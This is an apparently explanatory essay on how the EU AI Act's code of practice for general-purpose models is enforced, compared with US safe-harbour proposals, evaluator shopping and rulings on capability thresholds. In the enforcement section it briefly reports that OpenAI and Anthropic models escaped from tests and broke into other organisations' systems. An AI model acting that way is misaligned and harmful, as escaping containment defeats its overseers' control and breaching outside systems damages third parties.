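A developer that doesn't sign the code has to show by other means that it complies, for instance by comparing its measures with those in the code. The European Commission warns that non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories can leave at any time, and the AI Office reviews the code at least every two years.

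Meta refused to sign the EU's GPAI Code of Practice, citing "legal uncertainties", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. The code does leave some things unclear. More than a year after it was published, the European Commission, in *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), was still working out how to interpret one of the safety chapter's ten commitments, on who in a company is responsible for risk.

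If a developer followed a harmonised standard, the law would presume that it met the corresponding duties, and the Commission would have to prove otherwise. A signatory of the code of practice has no such presumption and still has to demonstrate its compliance. The Commission regards the code as a temporary tool until standards exist, but as of October it had not requested any for general-purpose models. It could give the code general validity through secondary legislation, though LexisNexis reported in February that codes of practice were among the items the Commission planned to set aside in 2026.

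A developer cannot determine from the code or a standard whether its model is in the class, but both can make the answer less important. Any developer may sign the safety chapter, even if none of its models has systemic risk. A developer that forecasts a score close to the threshold could adopt the measures early to avoid a sudden change, though this work may prove unnecessary.

The code also requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have already reached, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. They also run lighter tests at chosen points during development, such as after a certain amount of training compute.

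### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year after the duties began in August 2025, the European Commission treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical talks with developers the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for when talks are not enough.

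The first formal requests for information followed three weeks later. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, infers from these requests that the AI Office expects developers either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. The code is legally voluntary, but the Office now uses it as the standard for all developers.

Signing the code has not protected companies from scrutiny. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about incidents in which their models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission says it is still assessing the replies. If it fines either company, its reasons will show how much weight it gives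 to signing the code as a mitigating factor.

### Protection for firms that pass an evaluation

Some American proposals would have given developers more legal protection than the EU code does. An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from the same year, offered developers protection from some lawsuits if they published technical documentation, without requiring them to pass an evaluation.

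More recent federal proposals rely on evaluators but offer developers less. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have required large developers to undergo an audit by a licensed organisation every six months. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the audits in detail but mentions no protection from lawsuits for developers that do well.

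A safe harbour like the one in SB 813 could protect the developer of a dangerous model even after the model's test is out of date. An evaluator might reasonably have certified GPT-4 Turbo before the Naptime scaffold revealed how well the model could exploit software flaws. The developer could still have shown that certificate to a judge afterwards.

An expiry date limits this problem. In Ohio, companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework have a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches, but they must adapt within a year when the framework changes. A year is probably too long for leading AI models. The draft Great American AI Act also provided for supplemental reports when new information, unexpected abilities or major changes to a model cast doubt on an earlier finding.

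A developer that stops looking for new evidence will have none to report, so the protection should depend on continued testing as well as on a duty to report. It should cover fines for misjudging the developer's status, because that encourages the developer to ask about its status and to plan. It should not cover claims by people its model has harmed, since that would encourage neither and would leave those people to bear the losses from a mistaken test.

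### Slow answers and lenient evaluators

In 2017 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gave its first no-action letter to Upstart, a company that uses AI to assess borrowers. A second letter, in 2020, was meant to last three years. In 2022 Upstart asked the bureau to end it early so that it could add many new variables to its model without waiting for the bureau to review them. AI developers update their models more often than that, so they might give up slow rulings too.

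A statute could give the authority a deadline, say 60 days, to tell a developer whether the duties apply. If the authority missed it, the developer could act on its own reasonable assessment without risking a fine for the period before the answer arrived. The duties would still begin if the authority then decided that they applied. A deadline is useful only if the authority has enough staff to meet it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

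Developers that choose and pay their evaluators may also look for lenient ones. According to Bullock, the only deterrent under Illinois's law would eventually be the chance that a developer with a careless auditor loses a lawsuit. A safe harbour against lawsuits would remove that deterrent.

A developer can avoid the duties by shopping around for a low score, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model's true score is 53%, the threshold is 50%, and results from different laboratories have a standard deviation of 2 points. A single laboratory has a 7% chance of scoring the model below the threshold. If the developer commissions five laboratories and submits the lowest score, the chance rises to 29%.

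Bullock relies on federal licensing and conflict-of-interest rules to prevent lenient auditing. EU customs law offers a way to stop developers from shopping around for a favorable evaluation. Importers once had a reason to ask several countries for a tariff ruling and use the most favorable one, so the authorities now share a database and must refuse a second application from the same importer for the same goods. An AI authority could likewise keep a register of evaluations and require developers to enter each one before it starts.

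### A ruling on a model that is later upgraded

Suppose a statute sets a threshold of 50% on a test of 500 hacking tasks and resolves doubt about a model's score against the developer. If the score is the average of nine runs, the guard band is 0.8 points, so a model is exempt if it scores 49.2% or less. In January a developer asks for a ruling on a model that it will finish in June. It submits its training plan and a forecast score of 44%, with a standard uncertainty of 3 points.

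The authority replies in March. The model will be exempt for 12 months after release if it scores 49.2% or less under version 4 of the protocol, using a specified scaffold and token budget. The developer can calculate that the model has about a 4% chance of scoring higher, and decide whether to prepare for the duties anyway.

The finished model scores 45% and goes on sale in June. In October, a version with more training scores 48% and is also exempt. In December, another upgrade scores 51.5%, a score the ruling doesn't cover. The developer can release that version and accept the duties, or keep selling the October version until the exemption ends. Either way, it faces no penalty for its earlier sales. If an outside team published a scaffold that raised the October version's score to 56%, the developer would have to report it, and the authority could end the exemption from a stated date.

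The result would be different in the EU, where the Commission treats all versions a developer makes from the same large training run as a single model. The developer would have to notify the Commission again because of the December upgrade, and the Commission could then end the exemption for every version. This prevents a developer from keeping a nearly identical model outside the rules, but it also gives the developer a reason to hold back useful upgrades.

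Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer seeking FDA approval for a medical device can include a plan for future changes, and changes that stay within the plan need no new approval. An AI ruling could cover upgrades in the same way, as long as the developer tested each version before release and reported the score.

### Comparing the tools in practice

The better developers can forecast their own models' scores, the earlier a ruling can be useful. An authority could ask them to submit sealed forecasts before each large training run and again at the halfway point, then compare the forecasts with the official scores. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2 or 3 points, rulings before training would help all but the developers closest to the threshold. If the standard deviation was 10 points, the uncertain range would run from about 33% to 67%, and the authority should wait for a late checkpoint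 before ruling.

The Commission could publish how many requests for information it sends to signatories of the code of practice and to other developers, and how long each case takes. If signatories received fewer requests than other developers for similar models, signing the code would have practical value for them even without a presumption of conformity.

Models covered by a safe harbour need to be rechecked. An independent team could retest each one six months after its evaluation, using the best scaffold then available. If more than about one in 20 had crossed the threshold, the protection should expire sooner. If hardly any had, the legislature could let it last longer, which would give developers more time to plan.
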